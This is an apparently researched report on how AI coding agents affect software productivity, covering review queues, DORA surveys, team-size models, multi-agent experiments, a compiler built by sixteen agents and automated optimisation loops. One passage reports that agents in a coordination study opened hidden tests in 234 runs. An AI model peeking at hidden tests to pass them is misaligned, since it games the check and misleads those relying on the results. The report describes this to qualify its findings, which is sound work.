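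A newer model also does not always immediately help developers who already use an agent. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these users. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

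That share had little room to rise, since it was already above 90% before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of the pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so a merge was weak evidence of quality. The number of merged pull requests is more informative. Across six other model upgrades in 2026, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. A large first-week jump in merged changes is therefore unlikely, but people may need longer to learn what a new model can do, or may use it for harder changes. The comparison also does not show how much these developers would lose without an agent.

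Some of the time an agent saves on one task may be lost on the next. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game with either an agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic code snippets. Both used GPT-4.1, an older model. Students with the agent finished faster and produced more accurate code, but understood it much less well. When all the students then extended their games using only the chatbot, the agent group did not do much better, even though it started with more accurate code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. This problem may never affect developers who always have an agent, but it will affect those who have to explain or repair the code without one.

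The gain in releases allows a rough comparison between agents and hiring. If a whole team became 1.3 times as productive, matching that by hiring would take about 1.4 to 1.7 times the staff, using the earlier range of 0.5 to 0.8 for λ. This assumes that individual gains carry over to the team. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that agents raised coding productivity across 718 companies, but that reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, which limited the gain in finished software.

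## Can a small team with AI do the work of a larger one?

A small team with AI can replace a larger one only if it can review, test, and release code about as fast as its agents write it. Most companies specify what a change should do, write the code, have a colleague review it, test it with the rest of the product, and then release it. AI has sped up writing code far more than the other stages, so unfinished changes tend to pile up after the code is written.

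### Where the time saved on coding goes

A queue can grow much faster than the flow of work into it. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle ten changes a day and receive six. If changes arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula puts the average time from arrival to approval at 1/(10 − 6) of a day, or two working hours. If AI raises the flow to nine changes a day, the average rises to 1/(10 − 9), or a full day. The team submits 50% more changes but waits four times as long for each review, even though the reviewers are no slower. At ten changes a day, the queue would keep growing.

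Such a queue can cancel most of the time AI saves. Faster coding cut the earlier ten-day cycle to seven days, but if the extra code also doubles review time from two days to four, the cycle takes nine.

Something similar seems to have happened at many companies. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, studied more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. AI adoption was associated with 21% more completed tasks and 98% more merged pull requests, but also with 91% more review time and 9% more defects per developer, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026). If review time means how long the average pull request stays in review, about 3.8 times as many would be in review at any moment (1.98 × 1.91). Organization-wide measures of delivery stayed flat, according to Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*.

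Code from agents can also be harder to review. A human author can explain a change, but an agent's reasoning often disappears with the chat that produced the code, so reviewers have to work out the purpose from the code itself. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which most pull requests from agents waited a long time for review or were never reviewed.

Testing has recovered better than review. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes data from CircleCI, which sells automated testing and release tools. Early in 2026, oversized changes and broken builds overwhelmed many teams. By August, the success rate of tests on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low, and tests finished faster, but most teams still did not ship faster. The number of automated test runs on code still in development had risen by 40% since the first quarter,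 which suggests that people were starting more work than they finished.

Even approved code may wait a long time for release. In a 2025 survey by DORA, a Google Cloud research program on software delivery, 44% of respondents said that code took more than a week to go from a developer's commit to running in production, and only 24% said it took less than a day. For developers in the first group, saving an afternoon of coding barely shortens the total time from starting work to release.

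Companies can expand these later stages, but this takes effort. With the help of AI, Spotify more than doubled the number of code changes it merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). It then reviewed its quality controls and changed how it tests software, monitors it and undoes faulty releases. If a company clears all these queues, the first stage, deciding what to build, may become the bottleneck. Hans Dockter, who runs the software company Develocity, expects this in the company's *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC*.

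The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to a survey by the software company Atlassian (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026). Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. It's hard to know how much weight to give the drop, since the tools improved over the same year. Developers may be spending more of the saved time on checking, or they may have stopped noticing savings they now take for granted.

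### What the DORA surveys found

DORA surveys technology professionals about their work and looks for links between their practices and results. It measures throughput by how quickly and how often teams deliver changes, and instability by how often changes fail or need unplanned fixes.

DORA (2024) estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% lower delivery stability. This surprised DORA, because AI adoption was also associated with better documentation, better code and faster reviews, which had been linked to better delivery in earlier years. DORA suspected that AI had led people to make larger changes, which are slower to deliver and more likely to break something.

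A year later, the link with throughput had reversed in DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Respondents who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput and better products, but they still reported more instability. They reported about as much friction in their work as other respondents. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement" but were real.

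DORA tested whether faster delivery makes instability less harmful by letting teams fix their mistakes sooner, and found no evidence that it does. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout, however much people used AI.

DORA linked AI to slower delivery in 2024 and faster delivery in 2025. It thinks people, teams and tools had probably adapted in the meantime. But it also measured the outcomes differently in the two years, which could explain part of the reversal.

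Neither survey can show that AI caused the differences. A well-run company may both adopt AI early and deliver software quickly. The 2025 measure of adoption also combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it and how much they trust its output. People whose AI tools work well will trust them more, so good results could raise the adoption score even if adoption didn't cause them. All the answers are self-reported and come from a single point in time.

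The 2025 survey provides even less evidence about coding agents. Although 90% of respondents used AI at work, 61% said they never used it in a mode where it works largely without supervision. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to calculating financial returns, so it does not fill this gap. It describes productivity dipping while people learn the tools, check more code and adapt their release process, then rising well above its old level. DORA calls the depth and length of the dip unpredictable, so a company in the middle of one would struggle to tell whether its drop in productivity was temporary or permanent.

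### Can AI replace a partner?

A randomized experiment can separate the effect of AI from the effect of working at a good company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, reports one with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. In a one-day workshop, participants developed ideas for real product needs in their own part of the business.

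| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| A pair without AI | 0.24 standard deviations higher |
| One person with AI | 0.37 standard deviations higher |
| A pair with AI | 0.39 standard deviations higher |

If scores follow a bell curve, a typical proposal from a pair without AI would score higher than about 59% of proposals from people working alone without AI. One from a single person with AI would score higher than about 64% of them. People with AI also finished sooner, by about 16% when working alone and 13% in pairs.

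A partner therefore raised average quality by 0.24 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.02 with it. AI seems to have supplied much of what the partner would have known. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, while both groups proposed more balanced ideas with it. Partners still had some value, since pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas ranked in the top tenth. A company that wants one excellent product may care more about getting a top idea than about average quality.

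This result doesn't readily extend to a long engineering project, because nobody had to build the products, fit their work into a colleague's, or deal with the consequences of a bad decision six months later. The experiment also compared one person with two, and a pair has only one working relationship to manage, so it could hardly show the coordination costs of a large team. It also leaves open whether five people can replace fifty. The way AI filled gaps in people's expertise might carry over, because engineers also depend on colleagues who know things they don't.

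### One engineer in place of four

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, used AI to take on a project planned for a team of four. The project was a digital signature platform for people without an account at the bank. It had to work with the bank's older systems and meet its compliance rules, which makes it a harder test than a program written from scratch.

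The engineer had more than eight years of experience, four of them with the bank's technology and business. Four agents took over different roles. One drew up requirements, and a second read the project's nine code repositories and wrote detailed specifications. A third wrote the central business logic under the engineer's supervision. The fourth worked alone on routine parts, such as infrastructure and connections to other systems.

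From August to September 2025, the engineer delivered five features in three sprints of three weeks each. The plan had called for six sprints by the full team. The bank's automated checks required tests to cover at least 90% of the code, and all 113 integration tests passed. On first review, the engineer accepted 90% of the AI-written code without major changes. Testers found one defect before release, an accessibility bug, and none appeared afterward.

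The project took half the planned time with a quarter of the planned staff, so it used an eighth of the planned labour. Staff cost 60,000 reais instead of 492,000, and the AI tools cost about 5,000 to 7,000. But the plan may have allowed too much time. The same team had historically delivered four or five features in four sprints, so five features would have taken it four to five sprints. By that standard, the engineer was 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast and used between a fifth and a seventh of the labour.

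The study's comparison of effort per point seems less reliable than its count of features and weeks. Vilas Boas and colleagues report that effort fell from 8.93 to 2.2 hours for each point on the bank's complexity scale. They call this a 51% reduction, but it is 75%. The 2.2-hour figure is also doubtful, because the project's 890 points would then have taken almost 2,000 hours, far more than one person works in nine weeks. Elsewhere they give 0.46 hours per point, which fits the engineer's working time much better.

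The engineer's output rose from sprint to sprint, but each piece of work still took 15 to 20 days to get through the process. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute this to fixed windows for the final checks, accessibility approvals and handovers to other staff. So the engineer gained mostly by having more work under way at once. There is no comparable figure for the old team, which may have taken longer.

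Much of the time saved probably came from having fewer people to consult, a gain that faster coding alone would not have produced. In a normal team, a question that involves product design, architecture and security may have to wait for several meetings. The engineer could settle it with the agents in one session, which took minutes rather than days, according to the paper.

The study had no comparison team doing the same project in the usual way, and the engineer was one of the paper's authors. The engineer also relied on other staff to approve the software for release and on an accessibility specialist to sign off on each feature. Knowing the bank mattered a great deal, because most rework came from undocumented behaviour in its older systems. A newcomer with the same agents might not have known what to write in the specification or noticed when the code was wrong.

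Vilas Boas and colleagues do not generally recommend one-person teams, because the project stops if that person falls ill or leaves. They suggest two engineers who share the work, with part-time help from a product specialist, but they have not tested this arrangement. They also think larger teams are still needed when people disagree about what to build, nobody knows the field well, or a mistake could do serious damage.

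### Does AI make large teams less efficient?

The bank's experience fits a broader prediction by Liang, who calls it the AI-era Brooks's law. Liang argues that agents add to the coordination costs behind the original law, because everyone produces more that the others have to fit into their own work. In Liang's model, the time a project takes is:

time = cE/n + (β + γτ)n

Here E is the number of decisions in the project, n is the number of people, and c is the human effort each decision takes. The first term falls as more people share the work. The second rises by β + γτ with each new person, where β is the effort of keeping people's plans consistent, τ is the factor by which agents multiply each person's output, and γ is the effort of integrating that output.

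A team is the best size when another person would add as much time in coordination as they would save, which gives n = √(cE/(β + γτ)). Better agents reduce c and raise τ, both of which favor smaller teams. The first five columns below come from Liang's chosen values for a project of 5,000 decisions. The last column, calculated with the same formula, shows the smallest team that would finish as soon as fifty people without AI.

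| Output per person (τ) | Effort per decision (c) | Cost of each extra person (β + γτ) | Best team size | Time at that size | Team needed to match fifty without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 60 | 84 | 23 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 32 | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 18 | 55 | 5 |

Liang claims that five engineers with the best agents can match fifty without any. The formula supports this, giving a time of 107.5 for the five and 125 for the fifty. But these times are predictions from unmeasured values that Liang picked to illustrate the model. Liang also says that small startups with AI seem to be outperforming larger teams, but gives no figures.

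The result depends mostly on the assumption that agents cut the human effort per decision, c, to a tenth. The earlier GitHub study suggests a much smaller effect, with 2.8 times the commits but only 1.3 times the releases. If τ is 2.8 and c falls only to 1/1.3, a team needs 42 people to match 50, rather than 5. This probably understates the benefit of AI a little, because some coordination overhead already limits the number of releases.

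Rising coordination costs explain the smaller part of the drop in the best team size. With c at 0.1 and no integration cost, the best size would still fall from 100 people to 32, because there would be less human work to share. The integration cost then lowers it to 18. So someone could reject the AI-era Brooks's law entirely and still expect smaller teams.

The work of integrating code may also not rise in proportion to τ. A team that uses agents to build the same product ten times as fast has the same amount of code to integrate, unless the agents write more code for the same result. They do seem to write some extra, since commits have grown much faster than releases, but a tenfold increase in output need not mean ten times as much code to integrate.

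The model also assumes that everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, but the open-source records suggest that most people in large projects don't. A company with ten unrelated products could give each to a team of five and avoid most of the coordination. The best team size is then of little use in deciding how many people the company should employ.

AI could also reduce the work of coordination. An agent that can read the whole codebase can answer a newcomer's questions, so experienced colleagues spend less time on training. It can explain one team's code to another, update documents and check that two changes are compatible. The shorter consultations at Itaú suggest such a benefit, though they came partly from removing the colleagues, as does the link between AI and better documentation in the 2024 DORA survey. But Faros found longer reviews, and the 2025 survey found that AI users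 had about as much friction in their work as anyone else. For now, the evidence that AI increases that work seems somewhat stronger, but it comes mostly from companies that sped up coding before they improved anything else.

Easier coordination would not necessarily make large teams the best choice again. In Liang's formula, the best team size depends on the ratio of human effort to the coordination time each extra person adds. If agents cut effort to a tenth, coordination time per person would also have to fall to a tenth for a team of 100 to remain the best choice. A smaller reduction would still help. If AI halved the coordination time per person in the last row of the table, from 1.5 to 0.75, the best team size would grow from 18 to 26 and the project would take 39 units of time instead of 55. Better tools for reviewing and integrating code would therefore counteract the shift toward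 smaller teams caused by better tools for writing code.

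## Do teams of AI agents meet the same limits as teams of people?

A developer can also enlarge a team without hiring anyone, by running several agents on one project at the same time. Copies of an agent are available immediately, but they run into most of the problems that Brooks described in human teams. They duplicate work, make conflicting changes and build on each other's mistakes. In experiments so far, extra agents have often made a program somewhat better but have rarely finished it much sooner.

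### How agents divide a project

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, copied the way human programmers share code. In their system, a manager agent works out which parts of the project depend on which others. When a part is ready to be worked on, the manager assigns it to an "engineer" agent. Each engineer has its own copy of the code, so engineers cannot overwrite each other's files. The engineer tests its part and submits it, and the manager merges it into the main version. If the change conflicts with another engineer's, the engineer that submitted it has to fix the conflict. The manager then assigns any parts that were waiting for the merged part.

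On Commit0-Lite, a benchmark in which agents write Python libraries from scratch, a single agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.1%, and a team of one manager and four engineers scored 59.1%. Doubling the single agent's step limit barely changed its score. But the team took 2.3 times as long and cost 4.3 times as much, partly because merging and testing still happened one change at a time. A team with eight engineers scored lower than the team with four.

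Separate copies of the code mattered most when the work was hard to divide. In a test of reproducing research papers, agents that shared one copy scored 55.5%, a lone agent scored 57.2%, and agents with separate copies scored 63.3%.

The manager's choices also affected whether a team did better than a single agent. On one library, a single agent scored 17.4%. One team scored only 8.7% because its manager never assigned a file that many tests depended on, while another team, whose manager did assign it, scored 34.3%.

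Agents don't need the months that a human recruit may take to learn a codebase, but they start each new session with no memory of the project and have to learn it by reading. Starting fresh can also help. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) found in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that agents in very long sessions tended to keep making small edits to the same code with little improvement. Fresh sessions that took over the code made faster early progress in all six comparisons.

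### What agents need to tell each other

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded 1,902 runs in which up to 16 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on small Python tasks. In one task, where each agent held a different part of the specification, teams of two sent about 6 messages per run, teams of four about 29 and teams of eight about 71. In another, where each agent wrote one or more steps of a chain, the number of messages grew almost as fast as the square of team size, which is roughly how Brooks's count of pairs grows.

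Much of this growth came from a round of introductions early in the run. On a longer chain of sixteen steps, teams of eight and sixteen both sent about 47 messages, because the larger teams mostly wrote to everyone at once. So for agents too, the number of pairs overstates how much a large team coordinates.

Extra agents still caused extra work. When eight agents shared a specification with only four parts, the four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. Telling one agent it was the coordinator did not reliably help. Making the team communicate through shared files cut the text the models produced by about 42% for eight agents on the shared specification, but increased it by about 10% on the chain, where agents already passed work along in files.

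The clearest failure came from a chain of eight steps for calculating invoices. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight failed all ten. The specification required one step to pass on the tax unrounded and the next to round every figure at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent wrote both steps and could reconcile the two instructions. In the teams of eight, each instruction belonged to a different agent. These teams discussed rounding in all ten runs but never settled how to do it.

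Team size alone does not explain this, because sixteen agents completed the sixteen-step chain in all 20 runs under the same rules. The result seems to depend on whether the division of work leaves a decision that no single agent is responsible for. The success rates warrant some caution because the agents could access the hidden tests and opened them in 234 runs.

### When one agent beats a group

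*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent. The detailed results are in an earlier version, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025).

| Task | One agent | Teams, by structure |
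|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Up to 63.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% to 34.6% |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% to 51.1% |

In the financial task, one agent could read regulatory news while others studied company filings and operations. The planning task needed only a few steps, each depending on the last, so teams used their budget to discuss work that one agent could do alone.

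Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents is unlikely to help where a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they checked, though they call it a practical guide rather than a general law. Adding agents does not always help below that threshold. On a set of command-line tasks, a single agent scored 34.4% and a team with a central coordinator scored 27.8%.

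They also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated ones 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that errors cause. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Having a coordinator check the agents' work still seems worthwhile, since teams of independent agents did worst on both the planning and the software tasks.

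Because the budget was fixed, each member of a team had less computing to work with. The experiment therefore shows whether to split a given budget among agents, but not how much a developer would gain from a bigger budget, which is the relevant question when considering hiring.

Some experiments have let teams use more resources. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a study with more than 650 tasks, chosen so that two agents' changes were likely to conflict. The best agents lost nearly half of their ability when working in pairs, and letting them exchange messages made almost no difference. In one case, an agent warned that a planned edit would cause a conflict, and its partner made the edit anyway. Newer models may do better. *CooperAgents* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on ten pairs of features. One agent completed three pairs and a team completed six, but with so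 few pairs the difference could easily be chance.

In the most recent large comparison, Lyu and colleagues asked agents to build whole programs, either alone or with permission to launch up to 20 helper agents. On randomly chosen tasks, helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a lone agent did as well or better.

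A stronger model helped more than a bigger team. On 16 hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 56% of the tests alone and 65% with helpers. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 74% alone. Its computing cost was about a third of that of the older model's team, if both models are priced alike, but it took 67 minutes instead of about 42. Helpers added only about 3 points to the newer model's score, because it already spent longer checking its own work before stopping. Even with the older model, a one-sentence instruction to study the program it had to reproduce raised a lone agent's score by almost 7 points. This increased the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for adding helpers.

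### How much speed do extra agents add?

These experiments allow rough estimates of the parallelisation exponent λ for agents. The best speed data come from *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, in which Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents sets of twenty small programming tasks. In some sets almost all the tasks were independent, while in others most depended on earlier ones. The estimates below use a typical team size of 3.3 for this experiment, and a main agent with 7 to 10 helpers for the experiment by Lyu and colleagues.

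| Work | Speed compared with one agent | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly independent tasks, assigned in advance | 2.19 times | About 0.65 |
| All task sets, assigned in advance | 1.36 times | About 0.26 |
| All task sets, agents choose their own tasks | 0.88 times | About −0.1 |
| Building a library from a written description | 1.38 times | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| Rebuilding a complete program | 0.98 times | About 0 |

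The third row has a negative λ because the teams were slower than one agent. Agents that chose their own tasks overwrote each other's files, started parts before the ones they depended on existed, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything.

The last two rows differ mainly because the libraries' tests checked each part separately, while the complete programs could not pass any tests until an agent had written the file that joined the parts. After five minutes, teams had passed 47% of the library tests and lone agents 17%. On the complete programs, teams got to the joining file later than lone agents did.

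These values are close to the human ones, which were 0.5 to 0.8 for a long list of work and 0.2 or less for one particular product. The resemblance may be partly luck, because the helpers did not all work at once, which makes λ look too low, and teams spent some of the time they saved on improving the program. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) also found gains in quality rather than speed. Raising the average number of engineers from 2.0 to 6.4 left the total time at about 13 hours, while the cost rose from $199 to $429 and the score rose roughly in proportion to the cost.

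A low λ matters less for agents than for people, because agents are much cheaper. In the library experiment, helpers added $8.54 to the cost of a run and saved 7.3 minutes, or about $70 per hour saved. That could be a good price if an engineer is waiting for the result, but a bad one if the engineer has other work to do.

Practice seems to match the experiments. In 2025, Cognition, which makes coding agents, advised most people against multi-agent systems. In *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), the company reports that it now has several agents contribute ideas while only one writes the code. It still sees little real use of large groups of agents that all write code at once.

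### Sixteen agents build a compiler

In one of the largest public tests of AI agent teams, 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. A C compiler is a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, described the project in February 2026. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

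The team had no manager. An agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the others' changes and a new session began. Conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

At first the work was easy to share, because hundreds of separate tests were failing and each agent could pick a different one. Compiling Linux, however, was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Together they achieved no more than one agent would have. Within the same project, λ fell from perhaps close to 1 to about 0.

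Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault was in that selection, and smaller selections could narrow it down. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files, so the extra agents became useful again, but only because a person had found a way to divide the problem.

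Most of Carlini's effort went into tests and other feedback for the agents. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that blocked such changes. The $20,000 does not include Carlini's labour. There was no single-agent run for comparison, so it is unknown how much time the other fifteen agents saved.

The compiler was also unfinished. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, its assembler and linker were unreliable, and it could not build every project. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed but argued that such tools make designing software and maintaining code over the long term more important.

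Human attention also limits how many agents a developer can use. If an agent works for fifty minutes and then needs ten minutes of a person's time, one person can keep six agents busy, and adding a seventh would only make agents wait. Liang makes a similar point with Amdahl's law, treating the share of a project that needs new human thinking as the part that cannot be split among agents.

Carlini got around much of this limit by putting human judgment into tests that the agents could run on their own. A compiler suits that approach unusually well because good test suites already exist and GCC can serve as a reference for correct behavior. For most new products, someone first has to decide what correct behavior is.

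## How fast is automated optimisation when the goal is fixed?

When a computer can score every result, AI can run hundreds of iterations in the time a person takes to run a few dozen. Carlini's compiler agents partly worked this way, since they could test their own code. In automated optimisation, the whole goal is a score, such as how long a program takes to run, and AI keeps changing the program to improve that score.

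### How the loop works

A simple loop has five steps:

1. Measure the score of a program that already works.
2. An AI model proposes a change, usually after reading the results of earlier attempts.
3. A computer runs the changed program, normally with a time limit.
4. A fixed test scores the result.
5. If the score has improved, the changed program becomes the new starting point. If not, the old one stays. The loop then returns to step 2.

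In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a loop of this kind, called autoresearch, to speed up the training of a small language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that a coding agent ran 700 experiments in two days, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes also sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The agent had 630 lines of code to improve, far fewer than a leading AI company uses to train its models. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model for company data and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments.

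Some critics replied that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that also run experiments in a loop. AutoML systems tend to choose changes at random or by imitating evolution, usually from a fixed list of options. A language model can read research papers, work out why an experiment failed and write code for changes that nobody specified in advance.

Automated optimisation is fast mainly because no experiment has to wait for a person. Suppose a test takes five minutes, and a person needs another ten to read the result and write the next change. That allows 32 experiments in an eight-hour day. An agent that needs one minute instead of ten can run 80 in the same time, which is 2.5 times as many. Running around the clock triples that to 240, so the longer hours add more than the faster work does.

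Longer tests reduce this advantage. In the ten-day cycle described earlier, removing all six days of human work would still leave the four-day test run, so the cycle would be only 2.5 times as fast.

### A training program made 52 times faster

For about a year, Anthropic gave its new models the same optimisation task. Each model received code that trains a small language model and had to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

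Anthropic later found that the test had run on computers with different types of processor, so a model's score depended partly on which type it ran on. In June 2026, Anthropic repeated the test on a single type. Opus 4 scored about 4x, Mythos Preview 61x and the newer Mythos 5 70x. The scores changed, but Mythos Preview's was still about 15 times Opus 4's.

In the same rerun, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33x, compared with 51x for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The best attempts by Opus 4.8 came close to those of Opus 4.7, but it typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, treating the result as good enough. The score therefore partly measures how long a model continues optimising.

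The 52-fold speedup measures how much faster the finished program runs than the original code, so it depends heavily on how inefficient that code was. It does not show that the model works 52 times faster than a researcher, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training.

Another Anthropic test shows that a program's speedup is a poor measure of the work needed to achieve it. The model has to speed up a kernel, a small routine that does heavy calculation on a chip. Anthropic treats a 4x speedup as equivalent to one hour of human effort, 200x to eight hours and 300x to forty. A program with a 300x speedup is only 1.5 times as fast as one with a 200x speedup, but takes a person five times as long to produce. Mythos Preview reached 399x, which would probably have taken a person more than forty hours. Calculating how much faster the model was than a person would also require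 knowing how long the model took.

If a developer could make its real test runs 52 times as fast, the four-day run in the ten-day cycle would shrink to about two hours. Its staff would still need six days for coding and review, so the whole cycle would be about 1.65 times as fast. The shorter runs would also free computers for other experiments, which could matter more than the faster cycle to a company short of compute.

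### Nine agents on a research problem

A fixed score can also guide work that is closer to research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people will have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main experiment, the strong model had to learn to judge which of two chatbot answers was better.

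The score was the share of a performance gap that a training method recovered:

gap recovered = (result − weak teacher's performance) / (ceiling − weak teacher's performance)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. For example, if the weak teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a strong model that recovered 23% of the gap would be right 64.6% of the time, and one that recovered 97% would be right 79.4%.

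Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 97%. Their 800 agent-hours cost about $18,000 in total, or roughly $22 per hour. The teacher and student were small models, so each training run took less than two hours.

The comparison favoured the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with working versions of the researchers' methods and were free to invent new ones. The experiment does not show how much two people would have achieved in 800 hours. But elapsed time also matters to a developer choosing between agents and staff. Each agent worked almost 18 hours a day, and nobody had to recruit or train it.

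Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without giving them different directions. Those agents soon converged on a few ideas and made slower progress. Giving each agent its own direction reduced this duplication, as it can with human teams. But when the researchers made the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps, they did worse than with no set workflow, because they could no longer run a small test of a doubtful assumption before committing to a full training run.

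The agents' methods transferred unevenly to other settings. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on a set of maths problems but 47% on a set of coding problems, according to a passage quoted by Import AI (2026). The coding result was still about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. A second method worked on maths but failed on coding.

Wen and colleagues then tried another of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. The method had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4's result by only half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect their way of getting the model's judgments was too crude, so the method may still work at that scale. People had also chosen the problem, the data and the score before the agents began.

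### Gains in working products

Google DeepMind showed in 2025 that such a loop could improve systems already in use. Its AlphaEvolve system keeps a collection of programs instead of a single best one. AI models propose changes, automatic tests score them, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which programs to combine and change next. AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, according to Google Cloud.

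AlphaEvolve also made an important kernel in Google's Gemini models 23% faster, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the system cut the engineering time for such work from weeks to days. But Gemini's training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the kernel had accounted for about 5% of it. That saves a lot of money at Google's scale, but it would shorten a 100-day training run by only one day.

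Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists larger gains on other tasks. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a store of frequently used data. Similar work had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google sells access to AlphaEvolve and chose these examples, so they are probably among its best results.

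The best-measured example from 2026 comes from YouTube. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two connected loops for improving the models that recommend videos. In the fast loop, Gemini agents propose changes, train each new version for a few hours and usually score it on past data. In the slow loop, another agent selects the most promising versions for tests with real users, where feedback takes days or weeks. Both loops record their results in a shared journal, which the agents read before proposing more changes.

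The journal matters a great deal. In a smaller test of seven setups, the agent that could not see earlier results did worst, behind even an agent that could see them but used a weaker model.

People had run between one and ten experiments a week, and the agents ran about a hundred. With the earlier range of 0.5 to 0.8 for λ, matching even a tenfold increase by hiring would take 18 to 100 times the staff. Separate experiments are easier to divide than most software work, so the true multiple may be closer to ten. The AI models cost only about $20,000 over six months, but each experiment needed as much computing as before, so running ten times as many needed ten times the computing.

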